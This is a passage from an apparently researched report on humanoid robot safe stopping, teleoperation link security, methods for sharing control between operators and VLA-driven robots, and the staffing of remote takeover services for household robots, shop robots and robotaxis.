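Sometimes a humanoid robot can't stop upright. The software in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) continually estimates whether the robot can still come to a stand, and switches to a controlled fall if it can't. In simulation, it brought the robot to a stop from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions unlike those in its training. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) adopts a more realistic goal from car safety, the "minimum risk condition", a state in which the remaining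 risk is limited and acceptable. For a humanoid in a fast turn, that may be a soft fall away from people.

Robots that carry loads have a related problem, because cutting the power may release the load. Good mechanical design can help a robot hold itself and its load without power, so it can wait longer for a human. The arms on NimbRo's robot have brakes that engage when the motors lose power, so they can hold their position. A gripper that springs closed would keep hold of an object in the same way. Spot can sit down before its motors switch off, and Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* advises developers to use this option where possible, because the robot drops if the power goes off abruptly.

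### Attacks on the link

A connection that lets an operator take over a robot could also let an intruder take over. An ordinary heartbeat signal shows that somebody is connected, but not that they have permission. The robot also has to verify who is sending commands, encrypt the traffic and keep a record of who was in control.

An attacker who can't send commands may still be able to block the operator's. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* recommends sending data over several connections at once, rather than switching only when one fails, and keeping interruptions under about 200 milliseconds. If all the connections fail, the robot should be able to keep its balance without operator input. An attacker who blocks the link chooses when this fallback begins, so it has to work at any moment, even halfway down a flight of stairs.

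Local collision protection helps against intruders as well as mistakes. If the robot enforces its own limits on speed and force, and nobody can switch them off remotely, an intruder who gains control can do less damage. Honest operators have to work within the same limits, even when a job would go faster without them.

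## Sharing control during a takeover

When an operator takes control, the robot's software can keep proposing movements. A designer can discard these proposals, mix them with the operator's commands, or use them for only part of the job. One good reason to discard them is that the software has just failed or was about to. But the software may have failed at only one step, and an operator with a joystick and a camera view often needs help to move a robot arm well.

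### Blending two commands

A robot can execute a weighted average of the operator's command and its own. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, called this policy blending:

*a_executed* = *α* · *a_robot* + (1 − *α*) · *a_human*.

From here on, *α* is the robot's share of control, whereas the weight in the earlier formula for shared control was the person's share. At *α* = 0 the operator drives alone, and at *α* = 1 the robot does. Many older kinds of assistance fit the same formula. For example, a robot that finishes a grasp by itself once the gripper is close enough switches *α* from 0 to 1 at that point.

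Before it can help, the robot has to predict what the operator is trying to reach. The gripper's route so far is often better evidence than the simplest basis for a guess, which is how near each object is. Suppose the operator has moved the gripper 20 cm, and it is now 8 cm from a glass and 10 cm from a cup. The cup was 30 cm from the starting point, so the gripper has moved straight towards it. The glass was only 15 cm from the starting point, so reaching it by this route would take 28 cm, almost twice the direct distance. The cup is therefore more likely to be the goal, even though the glass is nearer.

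Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that the robot's share should depend on its confidence in this prediction. One of their measures of confidence is

*c* = max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*),

where *d* is the distance to the predicted goal and *D* is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If *D* is 40 cm, confidence is 25% when the gripper is 30 cm away and 75% when it is 10 cm away. "Timid" assistance keeps *α* small even when the robot is confident, and "aggressive" assistance allows a large *α* even when it isn't. Eight people tried assistance of this kind while steering a robot arm towards one of two objects. Aggressive assistance was preferable on hard tasks, and opinions were split on easier ones.

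*A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) concludes that the robot's share of control should depend partly on its confidence in the user. During a takeover, this should usually give the operator more control, because the robot's controller is the one that failed.

### Helping before the goal is clear

In a cluttered kitchen, the robot may not be able to identify the operator's goal until the gripper has almost reached it, so a method that waits for a confident prediction helps little before then. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) had the robot assist with all the possible goals at once, weighted by their probability.

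For each movement it could make, the robot calculates the cost of finishing the task afterwards, once for every goal. It then averages these costs:

*Q*(*a*) = Σ *b*(*g*) · *Q_g*(*a*).

Here *b*(*g*) is the probability that the operator wants goal *g*, and *Q_g*(*a*) is the cost of making movement *a* now and then continuing to that goal as well as possible. Suppose the operator wants the cup with probability 0.6 and the glass with probability 0.4. A step forward that brings the gripper 1 cm closer to both has an expected benefit of 1 cm. A step to the left that brings it 1 cm closer to the cup but 1 cm further from the glass has an expected benefit of only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 cm. The robot therefore moves forward, which is useful whichever object the operator wants.

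The exact problem is intractable, because the robot would also have to consider everything it might learn from the operator's future commands. Javdani and colleagues simplified it by pretending that the robot will know the goal at the next step, an approximation called hindsight optimization. They also inferred the goal only from the operator's commands and ignored how the robot had moved, because a robot that drifted towards the glass could otherwise take its own drift as evidence that the operator wanted the glass.

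In an experiment by Javdani and colleagues, people used a robot arm to grasp objects, once with this method and once with ordinary blending towards a predicted goal. They worked faster and gave fewer commands with the new method, but tended to prefer ordinary blending and described a trade-off between speed and keeping control. This preference surprised the researchers, because earlier work had closely linked satisfaction to speed.

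Two of the method's assumptions are questionable in a takeover. The robot needs a list of possible goals that includes the right one, so it can't help with a wine glass it hasn't detected. And in the experiments, the software calculated the remaining costs as if the user would let go and the robot would finish the task alone. A robot that has just called for help may not be able to do that.

### Three rules for sharing with a VLA

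A vision-language-action model (VLA) needs no list of goals, only a verbal instruction. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, blended a VLA's movements with a person's commands without retraining the model or changing how it works. Their controller, π0.5, proposes a change in the gripper's position and orientation at each step, and the person can do the same with a gamepad. When the person isn't touching the controls, *α* is 1 and the robot works alone. When the person gives a command, one of three rules sets *α*:

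- Takeover sets *α* to 0, so only the person's command counts.
- Equal blending sets *α* to 0.5.
- Agreement-based blending sets *α* according to how closely the two commands point in the same direction.

The third rule uses the angle *θ* between the commands:

*α* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−6 cos *θ*)).

If the commands agree exactly, cos *θ* is 1 and the robot's share is 0.998. If they are perpendicular, cos *θ* is 0 and the share is 0.5. If they are directly opposed, cos *θ* is −1 and the share falls to 0.002. For two commands of equal size, the rules give these results:

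| Angle between the commands | *α* by agreement | Movement with the agreement rule | Movement with equal blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.998 | The shared direction, full speed | The same |
| 45° | 0.986 | Less than 1° off the robot's course | Halfway between the two, at 92% of full speed |
| 90° | 0.5 | Halfway between the two, at 71% of full speed | The same |
| 180° | 0.002 | The person's direction, almost full speed | None |

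The last row shows the main weakness of equal blending. If the person's command is *h* and the robot's is −*h*, the robot executes 0.5*h* − 0.5*h* = 0 and stands still. Dragan and Srinivasa had shown more generally that if the robot's command is *k* times the size of the person's and points the opposite way, the two cancel when the robot's share, *α*, is 1/(*k* + 1). They also proved that the person can escape this deadlock by giving some other command, unless the robot's share and direction adjust to block every command. But the other command might move the robot sideways, which doesn't help much if the task requires backing up.

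The agreement rule practically rules out deadlock, which would require the robot's command to be about 400 times as large as the person's. Its weakness, shown in the row for 45°, is that an operator who steers slightly to the left of the robot's course has almost no effect, because the rule treats a difference of 45° as near-agreement. The operator has to exaggerate a small correction to get it, for example by steering at a right angle to the robot's course to produce a turn of 45°. Operators could probably learn this, but it is the opposite of what most people would try first.

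### What the SAPS user study found

Fourteen able-bodied people tried the three rules and ordinary teleoperation on two simulated tasks, placing cups on plates and putting objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup, watching through a webcam. They made three attempts at each task with each method, without knowing which was active. Zhou and colleagues also tested the robot acting alone.

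| | Robot alone | Teleoperation | Takeover | Equal blending | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation** | | | | | |
| Success | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
| Mean time when successful | 13.3 s | 23.2 s | 21.4 s | 17.8 s | 20.3 s |
| Time with the person active | 0% | 100% | 32.2% | 46.5% | 42.9% |
| NASA-TLX | n/a | 49.0 | 32.2 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| **Real robot** | | | | | |
| Success | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
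| Mean time when successful | 44.8 s | 42.4 s | 37.8 s | 34.4 s | 36.1 s |
| Time with the person active | 0% | 100% | 44.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| NASA-TLX | n/a | 53.8 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |

On the real robot, all three rules led to significantly more successes than teleoperation. The controller almost always failed by itself, but it roughly doubled the success rate of the people working with it. It evidently did parts of each task well, and people could steer it through the rest.

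In simulation, only the agreement rule significantly improved on teleoperation. Equal blending had the same success rate as teleoperation and a slightly higher workload. Zhou and colleagues think the likely reason is that one task required people to keep moving in the opposite direction to the VLA, which is where equal blending fails.

On the real robot, the rule that removes the VLA's influence on the arm whenever the person steers had the highest success rate. Strictly speaking, this is traded control, and the robot contributed by taking over again each time the person let go. But the study doesn't prove that trading is better than blending, because it compared each rule with teleoperation, not with the other rules.

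The advantage over teleoperation is also partly because the teleoperation was hard. People on the real robot had 50 seconds per attempt, and their successful attempts by teleoperation took 42 seconds on average, so many of the failed attempts may have just run out of time. In a separate simulated test with an expert, tripling the time limit raised teleoperation's success on short tasks from 47% to 87%. Experts with enough time hardly needed help to succeed. In ten harder simulated tasks, teleoperation succeeded 98.8% of the time and the three rules 92.6 to 97.4%. Sharing control still saved the expert a lot of work, because successful attempts took 11 to 13 seconds instead of 46, and the expert gave commands in at most 30% of the steps.

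The results for experts are probably the better guide for a remote takeover service with trained operators, and they suggest that sharing control mainly saves time and effort. The service's conditions would also be harder in some ways than the study's. In the study, the delay between the controller and the real robot was about 15 milliseconds, nobody wore a headset, and people watched each attempt from the beginning.

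The four tasks in the user study were also ones at which the VLA was very weak. In a simulated kitchen used by Zhou and colleagues, π0.5 completed 91.3% of short tasks by itself, and an expert with the agreement rule raised this to 94.9%. The gain was larger over chains of five tasks, where errors accumulate, with the share of chains completed rising from 63% to 77%. The expert gave commands in only 14% of the steps.

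### Asking for the person at the moment of contact

*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also shares control between a person and π0.5, but it requests human input when the robot is about to touch or release something. The paper reports that the VLA often interprets the task correctly and moves to the right place, then fails because its grasp is slightly off or it lets go too early.

A small neural network uses wrist camera images to estimate how likely the gripper is to be about to interact with an object. It classified 81% of test images correctly. If the estimated likelihood is high and the VLA is about to open or close the gripper, the system suspends the gripper command and alerts the person with an on-screen message and a joystick vibration. The person guides the grasp or release, and the VLA then continues. The person can also step in at any other time by moving the joystick.

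This gives the person the opposite part of the job from the one they have under the distance-based measure of confidence. That measure increases the robot's share of control as the gripper nears the object, because the prediction of the goal becomes more certain. But the robot may be unable to pick up a cup even when it has a confident prediction of which one the operator wants.

Song and colleagues don't average the two commands. Their VLA produces a movement by starting with random numbers and refining them in several steps. At each step, Assistron pushes the result towards the joystick command. The aim is to find a movement that fits both the command and what the VLA has learned, following Bayes' rule:

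*p*(movement | command) ∝ *p*(command | movement) · *p*(movement).

The last term is the probability the VLA gives a movement before the person intervenes. Suppose a robot can pass a pillar on either side, and the VLA gives 70% to the right and 30% to the left. The person steers left, a command ten times as likely from someone who wants to go left as from someone who wants to go right. The odds for left become 0.3 × 10 to 0.7, which raises its probability to 81%. The robot will probably pass on the left, whereas an average of the two routes would run into the pillar.

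Song and colleagues compared the methods on a task in which people put a grape in a drawer. Their method produced shorter movements than averaging or plain teleoperation, and was faster than teleoperation.

In the main Assistron experiment, 17 novices rearranged a table to match a picture. They had seven minutes to do five jobs, including opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup. With the joystick alone, people completed 96.3% of the jobs in an average of 306 seconds. With Assistron they completed 91.3% in 325 seconds, but they were active for only 57% of that time, including the time they spent giving spoken instructions. They also found the work less mentally and physically demanding. The VLA with spoken instructions but no joystick completed only 13.7%.

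These people did slightly worse with help than without it, whereas the SAPS participants did far better with help. The seven-minute time limit probably explains some of the difference, because it was long enough for slow but careful driving. Less skilled people also gained more from Assistron. Similarly, sharing control in SAPS raised success rates much more for the user study's participants, whose experience varied widely, than for experts.

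A robot that asks for help at contact would call someone several times while clearing one table, because each of the five jobs involves at least one contact. This suits a person who stays with the robot, such as a disabled user in the same room, but a remote operator who has to connect for every grasp would spend more time connecting than helping.

### Dividing the job without blending

Control can also pass between the person and the robot action by action. In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lin, Krishnan and Li (2023) compared two such arrangements. In what they called shared control, the person used hand motions to move the robot's arm near an object, then pressed a button to have the robot grasp or place it. In supervisory control, the robot did the whole job and the person corrected its mistakes. Thirteen people sorted three objects into coloured boxes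 while watching through cameras.

When the robot made no mistakes, supervisory control took 44 seconds, shared control 83 and manual control 116. Supervisory control also had by far the lowest workload, and 12 of the 13 participants liked it best. But participants looked at the relevant parts of the screen only 48% of the time under supervisory control, compared with 63% under shared control and 71% under manual control.

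Lin and colleagues then made the robot err in one, two or three of its six actions. In some trials it went for the wrong object or box, and in others it chose correctly but missed the grasp or put the object slightly out of place. More frequent errors generally made the work slower. Choosing the wrong object caused more delay than missing the right one, because the person had to move the arm further to correct it. When errors were frequent, five people preferred manual control, but five still preferred supervisory control. People failed slightly more often under supervisory control (7 of 78 trials) than under shared control (5 of 78), but the difference is too small to mean much. Some felt more engaged under shared control and better able to catch errors.

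Ease of correction also mattered in an earlier study from the same university, Worcester Polytechnic Institute. In *Design of a High-level Teleoperation Interface* (2020), White, Bisland and colleagues had 25 people stack three cups with either a gamepad or an on-screen menu of actions such as "pick" and "place". If the software detected a missed grasp, the menu offered to try again, continue or cancel. People were faster with the menu. Even when the robot was made to miss 45% of its grasps, only one person switched their preference to the gamepad. The errors lengthened the task and made people more frustrated, but otherwise had little effect on workload.

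Both studies used errors that the researchers had designed, but current robots fail differently. If each grasp misses at random 45% of the time, three misses in a row happen only 9% of the time, so trying again usually works. But in the failures that Ma and colleagues inspected, π0, an earlier VLA from the same family as π0.5, often repeated the same unsuccessful grasp, and trying again doesn't help a robot that fails for the same reason every time. The VLA with only spoken instructions scored just 13.7%, which also suggests that the good results for supervisory control don't carry over to a robot that can't do the basic actions reliably.

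Assistron gives the precise movements to the person, whereas Lin and colleagues gave them to the robot in their 2023 study. Both choices make sense in their own setting. Lin and colleagues told the robot in advance where every object was, so its grasps were accurate unless they deliberately made it miss. A VLA has to find the object from camera images, and a small error in position can spoil a grasp. The designer of a takeover service therefore needs to know which steps their own robot fails at, and can't rely on a general rule about which movements suit robots.

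### Carrying the error into the takeover

The main objection to all these methods is that the person has stepped in because the controller is wrong, and shared control still leaves it some influence over the robot. How much harm this does depends on the size of the robot's share and the kind of error.

Blending works very well when the robot is right. In *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) had 24 people move a robot arm between small targets, with the robot's share of control set to 0, 0.4 or 0.8. As the robot's share rose, people moved faster and trusted the robot more, and their workload generally fell. The fitted equation implies that a share of 0.8 cut the time for the hardest movements by about a third. But the robot always had the correct target and moved accurately to it, and Pan and colleagues warn that robot errors could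 change the results.

The blending formula shows what such an error would cost. Suppose the robot aims at a point that is a distance *e* to the right of the target. For the gripper to reach the target, the operator has to aim to the left of it by

*αe*/(1 − *α*).

If the robot aims 2 cm too far to the right, the operator must aim 1.3 cm to the left of the target when the robot's share is 0.4, and 8 cm when it is 0.8. The targets in the experiment were 1 or 2 cm wide. An operator might learn to compensate for a constant error, but a VLA's error can change with every new camera image. Over a slow connection, the operator may also be unable to tell whether the gripper is drifting because of the robot, the delay or their own hand.

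Bayesian sharing fails when the VLA makes a different kind of large error, giving the correct action a very low probability. Suppose the VLA in the pillar example gives only a 1% probability to passing on the left, perhaps because it hasn't detected an obstacle on the right. The same command from the person then raises that probability to only 9%, so the robot would most likely still go right. The designer can give the person's commands more weight. If the system treated a command to go left as a thousand times more likely from someone who wants to go left than from someone who wants to go right, the probability would rise to 91%. But the more the system relies on the person, the closer it comes to plain teleoperation.

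Song and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their method assumes that the right correction is something the VLA might have done anyway, and they say it can't reliably correct severe misunderstandings of the instruction. In one demonstration, the robot had opened a drawer and was then told to put a grape inside. It stayed at the drawer instead of fetching the grape, until the person helped it move away. The correction worked in that case, but Song and colleagues say this kind of confusion sometimes forced people to override misaligned movements, and they attribute Assistron's slightly lower score to it.

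The objection is therefore strongest when the robot is pursuing the wrong goal, because everything it does then hinders the operator, and much weaker when the robot has the right goal but fails at one step. A VLA that reaches for the right cup but closes its gripper 1 cm too early can still carry the cup across the kitchen once the operator has corrected the grasp. An operator may be able to fix a wrong goal with a new spoken instruction, but if the robot doesn't follow it, sharing control makes little sense.

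### An override and what it costs

Letting the operator switch off the robot's influence answers the objection only if the override is complete, and current systems stop short of that. Assistron passes even manual commands through the VLA and leaves a fallback to pure teleoperation to future work. The takeover rule in SAPS sets *α* to 0 for the arm, but only while the person is giving a command. If the operator pauses to look around, the untrusted controller regains the arm at once. On the real robot, the gripper follows a separate rule that protects the person's open or close command for only five seconds.

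These rules suit a study in which a person corrects a robot many times in 50 seconds. In a remote takeover after a failure, the robot should hold still when the operator lets go, and its controller should stay off until the operator deliberately turns it back on. The robot's independent limits on force and speed should stay active even during an override.

A complete override removes the useful help together with the harmful. In the SAPS user study, people without help succeeded in 34.5% of attempts on the real robot, less than half their success rate with the takeover rule. For the expert on the ten simulated tasks, losing the help mostly meant taking longer, 46 seconds instead of 11 to 13. A robot that can safely hold its position can wait the extra half-minute, but one holding a pan of hot oil may not be able to.

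An operator also has to notice that an override is necessary, which is easy if the robot pulls in the opposite direction but hard if it pulls slightly to one side. Starting every takeover with the robot's controller off avoids this problem, because the operator then sees how the robot responds to their commands alone. The operator can turn the controller back on for parts of the job it does well, such as carrying an object, and switch it off again before the next grasp. Hand-in-the-Loop's option of nudging a robot while its controller runs would be useful when the controller is back on.

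A robot can also give advice without moving its own arm or wheels. Mbanisi and Gennert (2022), in *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots*, had software work out a safe route for a simulated robot through a crowded hall. The software then drew the route on the operator's screen, pushed the joystick gently towards it, or did both. The push was proportional to the difference between the suggested command and the operator's actual command. The operator can easily override a weak push, but a strong one can leave the software in control in practice.

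The 15 participants preferred the drawn route combined with the joystick forces to either alone, though the combination didn't improve their navigation. An operator shown a bad route on a screen loses only the time it takes to recognize and ignore it, so displaying a route is a safer way to use a controller that has just failed than letting it share control of the movement.

### When people prefer control

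Some people want to keep control even when sharing it would improve the result. Zhou and colleagues tested SAPS with a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia at his home. He used his remaining shoulder movement to operate large joysticks and buttons. With the real robot, sharing control reduced his task times by 15.5% without changing his success rate. But he rated teleoperation as less work (27.5 on the NASA-TLX, compared with 36.7 to 44.2 for the three rules) and ranked it first. He also ranked it first in simulation, where he had rated two of the three rules as less work than teleoperation.

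He was very experienced at controlling robots, had no training with the shared methods, and didn't know which one was active. More practice might have changed his mind. Still, Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some users also preferred keeping control to getting the best performance. People who used Assistron rated it quicker and easier than the joystick alone and said they would be more willing to use it again, but they trusted it less and felt less strongly that the robot did what they wanted.

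Other users preferred more help from the robot. Most people in the SAPS user study ranked a shared method first, and on the real robot nobody ranked teleoperation first. Some of Lin and colleagues' participants wanted the robot to do the whole job even when it often made mistakes. This may be because people value help more when they find the task hard without it, as Dragan and Srinivasa suggested to reconcile earlier conflicting results. The man with quadriplegia was good at teleoperation and found it easy, so he had less to gain from help.

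The weight a designer should give these preferences depends on whose robot it is. For a disabled person who uses a robot arm at home, doing something themselves can be part of the point, so a faster system that takes this away may be worse. A paid remote operator loading a stranger's dishwasher has less claim to decide how it is done. But an operator who doesn't trust the assistance will probably switch it off or fight it, much as operators fought Chiou and colleagues' automatic switcher, so its measured benefits may not carry over to daily use.

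## Staffing remote takeover in commercial services

A company that assigned a trained operator to each robot would pay a full wage for every robot, in addition to the cost of the robot. This can make sense where the work is dangerous or operators' wages are low. Otherwise, remote takeover pays only if one operator can serve several robots. But the more robots an operator serves, the more likely the operator is to be busy with one when another needs intervention.

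### How many robots one person can serve

Researchers call the number of robots that one operator can serve the fan-out. A simple formula for it is

fan-out = 1 + (time a robot runs unattended)/(time a person spends helping it).

If a robot runs for 20 minutes between calls and each call takes 2 minutes, the fan-out is 1 + 20/2 = 11. After helping one robot, the operator spends 20 minutes helping the other ten, and by then the first robot needs help again.

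Unattended time is hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) gave simulated search robots random goals and timed how long they ran before arriving or getting stuck. These times were consistently too long, because people operating the robots didn't leave them alone for that long. They steered robots away from dead ends early and set them short goals because they didn't trust the software with long ones. Olsen and Wood got better results by measuring how long each robot made progress after a command.

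Helping a robot also takes longer than the time spent at its controls. The operator has to choose which robot to help, catch up on its situation, decide what to do and then give the command. Olsen and Wood found that giving the command was a minor part of the total time. Choosing a robot and catching up on its situation probably take longer in a bigger fleet. If this raised the help time in the example from 2 minutes to 3, the fan-out would fall from 11 to below 8.

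In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) argue that operators of large fleets can no longer tell which robot needs them most. They built software that models how an operator chooses which robot to help, then makes that choice automatically. The software helped in a simulated navigation task with twelve participants, where a bad choice could not injure anyone.

### Why eleven is too many

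The formula assumes that robots ask for help one after another, but real calls come at random and sometimes together. Suppose that running times and help times both follow an exponential distribution, so that a robot that has run for an hour is no likelier to call in the next minute than one that has just restarted. The averages are still 20 minutes and 2 minutes. Queueing theory then gives these results for a single operator:

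| Robots | Calls that find the operator busy | Average wait | Calls that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 0.2 min | 5.5% |
| 5 | 35% | 0.9 min | 24% |
| 10 | 73% | 3.5 min | 61% |
| 11 | 79% | 4.3 min | 68% |

With ten robots, the average wait for help is longer than the help takes, even though the operator is idle about a fifth of the time. The company can't use that idle time to shorten the queue, because the operator is idle only when no robot is calling.

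Pooling operators shortens the time robots wait for help. If two operators share 20 robots instead of each handling ten, the average wait falls from 3.5 minutes to 2.2 because a robot waits only when both operators are busy. Remote operators can form much larger pools than technicians who have to walk to each robot.

The right fleet size also depends on what the company wants from its operators. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a system for collecting demonstrations in which one person takes over from a group of robot arms for the difficult parts of their tasks. Its rule for the number of arms also gives 11 for the figures above, but as a minimum, because the aim is to keep the person busy and a waiting arm does no harm. For a takeover service, 11 is a maximum, and the company should stay well below it.

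*HELP* (2026) reports a real arrangement in which two people supervise twelve robots. A teleoperator wearing a headset handles all the takeovers, while a floor operator watches the robots, resets their tasks and decides which ones need a takeover. A predictive model can also alert the teleoperator. This division of labour is useful in a laboratory or factory, but a household has no floor operator.

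### When a wait is harmless

Waiting for an operator only causes delay if the robot can stay safe in the meantime, as the cart in the empty aisle can. But suppose a household robot can safely hold a hot pan for only one minute. With ten robots per operator, help would come too late for 61% of calls like this. Even with two robots per operator, it would come too late for about one call in 18, and the operator would still need time to look around.

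An emergency service should therefore set a deadline and count how many calls miss it, rather than target the average wait. The order of the queue matters too. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) discusses several rules, including first come, first served, shortest job first, and giving some requests priority. A service could answer the robot with the pan before a robot that has dropped a cup, but only if the software flags the pan as urgent and the operator can safely leave the robot they are already helping.

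Appointments avoid the problem almost completely. If ten households book an operator at different times, their calls overlap only if a session runs over, so the simple formula is nearly correct.

### NEO's appointments and Tau's technicians

1X employees take over NEO remotely by appointment. They work at the company's headquarters in California, and the owner can end a session at any time in an app, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. BGR estimates that any task longer than about 30 seconds is probably too much for NEO alone. According to The Robot Report, 1X says that from the first day NEO will open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. The robot costs $20,000, or $499 a month.

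The heise online article *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that production had begun and that the first private deliveries were planned for the end of the year. No customer had used the service at that point, so these descriptions are mostly company promises. 1X has not published how often its experts step in.

An appointment also tests very little of what an unplanned takeover requires. The operator is ready at the agreed time, the robot is presumably standing still, the owner expects the connection, and no detector has to trigger it. A thousand successful laundry sessions would show that 1X's employees can fold laundry through NEO, but not that one of them would connect if a robot got into trouble unexpectedly.

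CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes an invitation-only pilot, open to 1,000 households, in which a humanoid from the San Francisco company Tau Robotics cleans a home for $30 an hour. Technicians in VR goggles see through the robot's cameras, supervise its software and step in when it gets stuck. They also do much of the ordinary work. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News that the robot doesn't know how to climb stairs or where to vacuum, and that humans mostly direct it.

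Tau's technicians are already watching and need no time to connect, so its arrangement is much closer to an emergency safeguard than NEO's. Koch says the technicians keep people and robots from getting too close together and can put a robot into a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor. This safeguard still depends on the technician's attention, the connection and what the robot's two cameras can see, which probably doesn't include a child coming up from behind. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in the same report that humanoids are heavy, can fall, and may thrash about as they try to get up.

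CBS News doesn't report how many robots each technician watches or how often technicians step in. The prices suggest that Tau can't afford one technician per robot for long. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, so it would have to clean for about 1,670 hours to earn that back, even if Tau didn't have to pay the technicians. Koch expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029. If Tau assigns more robots to each technician in the meantime, it will save money but move from continuous watching towards the queue described above.

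### Shop robots with operators in Manila

Telexistence, a Tokyo company whose robots restock drinks in the back rooms of convenience stores, runs a larger service of unplanned takeovers. About 60 people in Manila monitored its robots in over 300 Tokyo stores around the clock, according to an October 2025 investigation by the news site Rest of World, partly reprinted in Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*. When a robot dropped a can, someone would put on a headset and use joysticks to recover it. The operators work for a partner company, Astro Robotics, which employed just over 30 operators in December 2023, according to Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023).

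Telexistence is unusual because there are published figures for how often its robots need help. They don't agree very well:

- NVIDIA, which supplies Telexistence with hardware, says that the robots restock drinks automatically more than 98% of the time.
- Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*, a summary of the Rest of World investigation, says that the robots falter about 4% of the time and that each operator watches up to 50.

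If 4% meant that each robot needed a person for 4% of its working time, 50 robots would need 50 × 0.04 = 2 people on average, too many for one operator to replace. The 4% may instead be a share of drinks. Telexistence estimates, according to NVIDIA, that a busy store restocks more than 1,000 drinks a day. If only 2% of those went wrong, 50 robots in busy stores would produce 1,000 failures a day, or one every 86 seconds. One operator could keep up only if most stores were quieter, most recoveries took well under 86 seconds, or colleagues handled some of the failures.

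The arrangement can tolerate such uncertainty because a fallen can in a back room is not urgent. Telexistence's service is therefore good evidence that a company can run unplanned headset takeovers every day across about 3,000 km, but weak evidence about emergencies. Its robots also have an easier job than a household robot, since the shelves and drinks are much the same in every store.

### Robotaxis that ask for advice

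Robotaxi companies need far fewer staff per vehicle than remote driving does, mostly because their staff give remote assistance, responding to the vehicle's requests for help without steering it. Waymo had about 70 assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to its *Advice not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though part of the fleet is always parked or charging. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated trucks driven remotely. Losses from waiting rose steeply once there were fewer than 0.6 operators per truck, or about 1.7 trucks per operator. Operators could cover more than one truck because they could drive another during the gaps between trips.

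The Waymo figures became public during an inquiry by the US senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies that month. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Company responses to RAO letter* (2026) collects their replies, in which "RAO" stands for remote assistance operator. The same office gathered further figures from the companies for its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All of the figures below are the companies' own:

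| Company | Where the staff work | One-way latency | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | No, except to prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Zoox | Several US centres | 333 ms at worst | No |
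| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | US | 200 ms | No |
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pittsburgh | Not given | No |

Waymo's exception covers a car that has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent in the US could make it creep forward at fixed steering angles until it was out of the lane. Waymo says nobody had used this tool outside training. Tesla's staff can take direct control only after everything else has failed, and the car must be stationary when they start. Tesla's reason is that driving the car out of a bad spot is faster than sending somebody to fetch it.

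Markey's office treats the latencies as a serious risk and cites research in which a 300 ms delay could make remote driving dangerous. That finding is harder to apply to remote advice. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average after the car requests one. If that means five seconds, the extra 100 ms each way to the Philippines makes up 200 ms, or 4%, of the total. Latency matters much more for Tesla, which gave no figure. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 m in 300 ms.

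A remote adviser's mistakes can matter more than delays. All seven companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But his report cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A car's software can probably reject a suggested path with a cyclist in it, but it is less likely to detect a wrong answer to a question it couldn't resolve by itself.

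### What the companies didn't disclose

Markey asked the seven companies how often their vehicles request help and how often a person's answer changes what the vehicle does, but none told him. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. That shows the kind of question has changed, but not whether the vehicles ask fewer of them.

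Waymo's staffing only loosely limits how many answers its remote agents could give per ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo gives about 400,000 rides a week, so agents could spend an average of at most 106 seconds on each ride. If an answer takes ten seconds of an agent's time, they could be giving anywhere from almost no answers to ten per ride.

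Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because its cars send requests even when they could proceed, and usually resolve the question before anybody answers. This objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the other number Markey asked for, the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the driving plan, which Waymo also withheld as confidential. The most useful figures for judging remote assistance as a safeguard would be how often a car couldn't continue without an answer and how long the slowest answers took.

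The companies did describe what happens when nobody answers. Aurora's truck is supposed to pull off the road by itself. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can move sessions to another centre, call in more people or take robotaxis out of service. The last option is particularly sensible because fewer vehicles means a shorter queue when no more operators are available.

### When every vehicle calls at once

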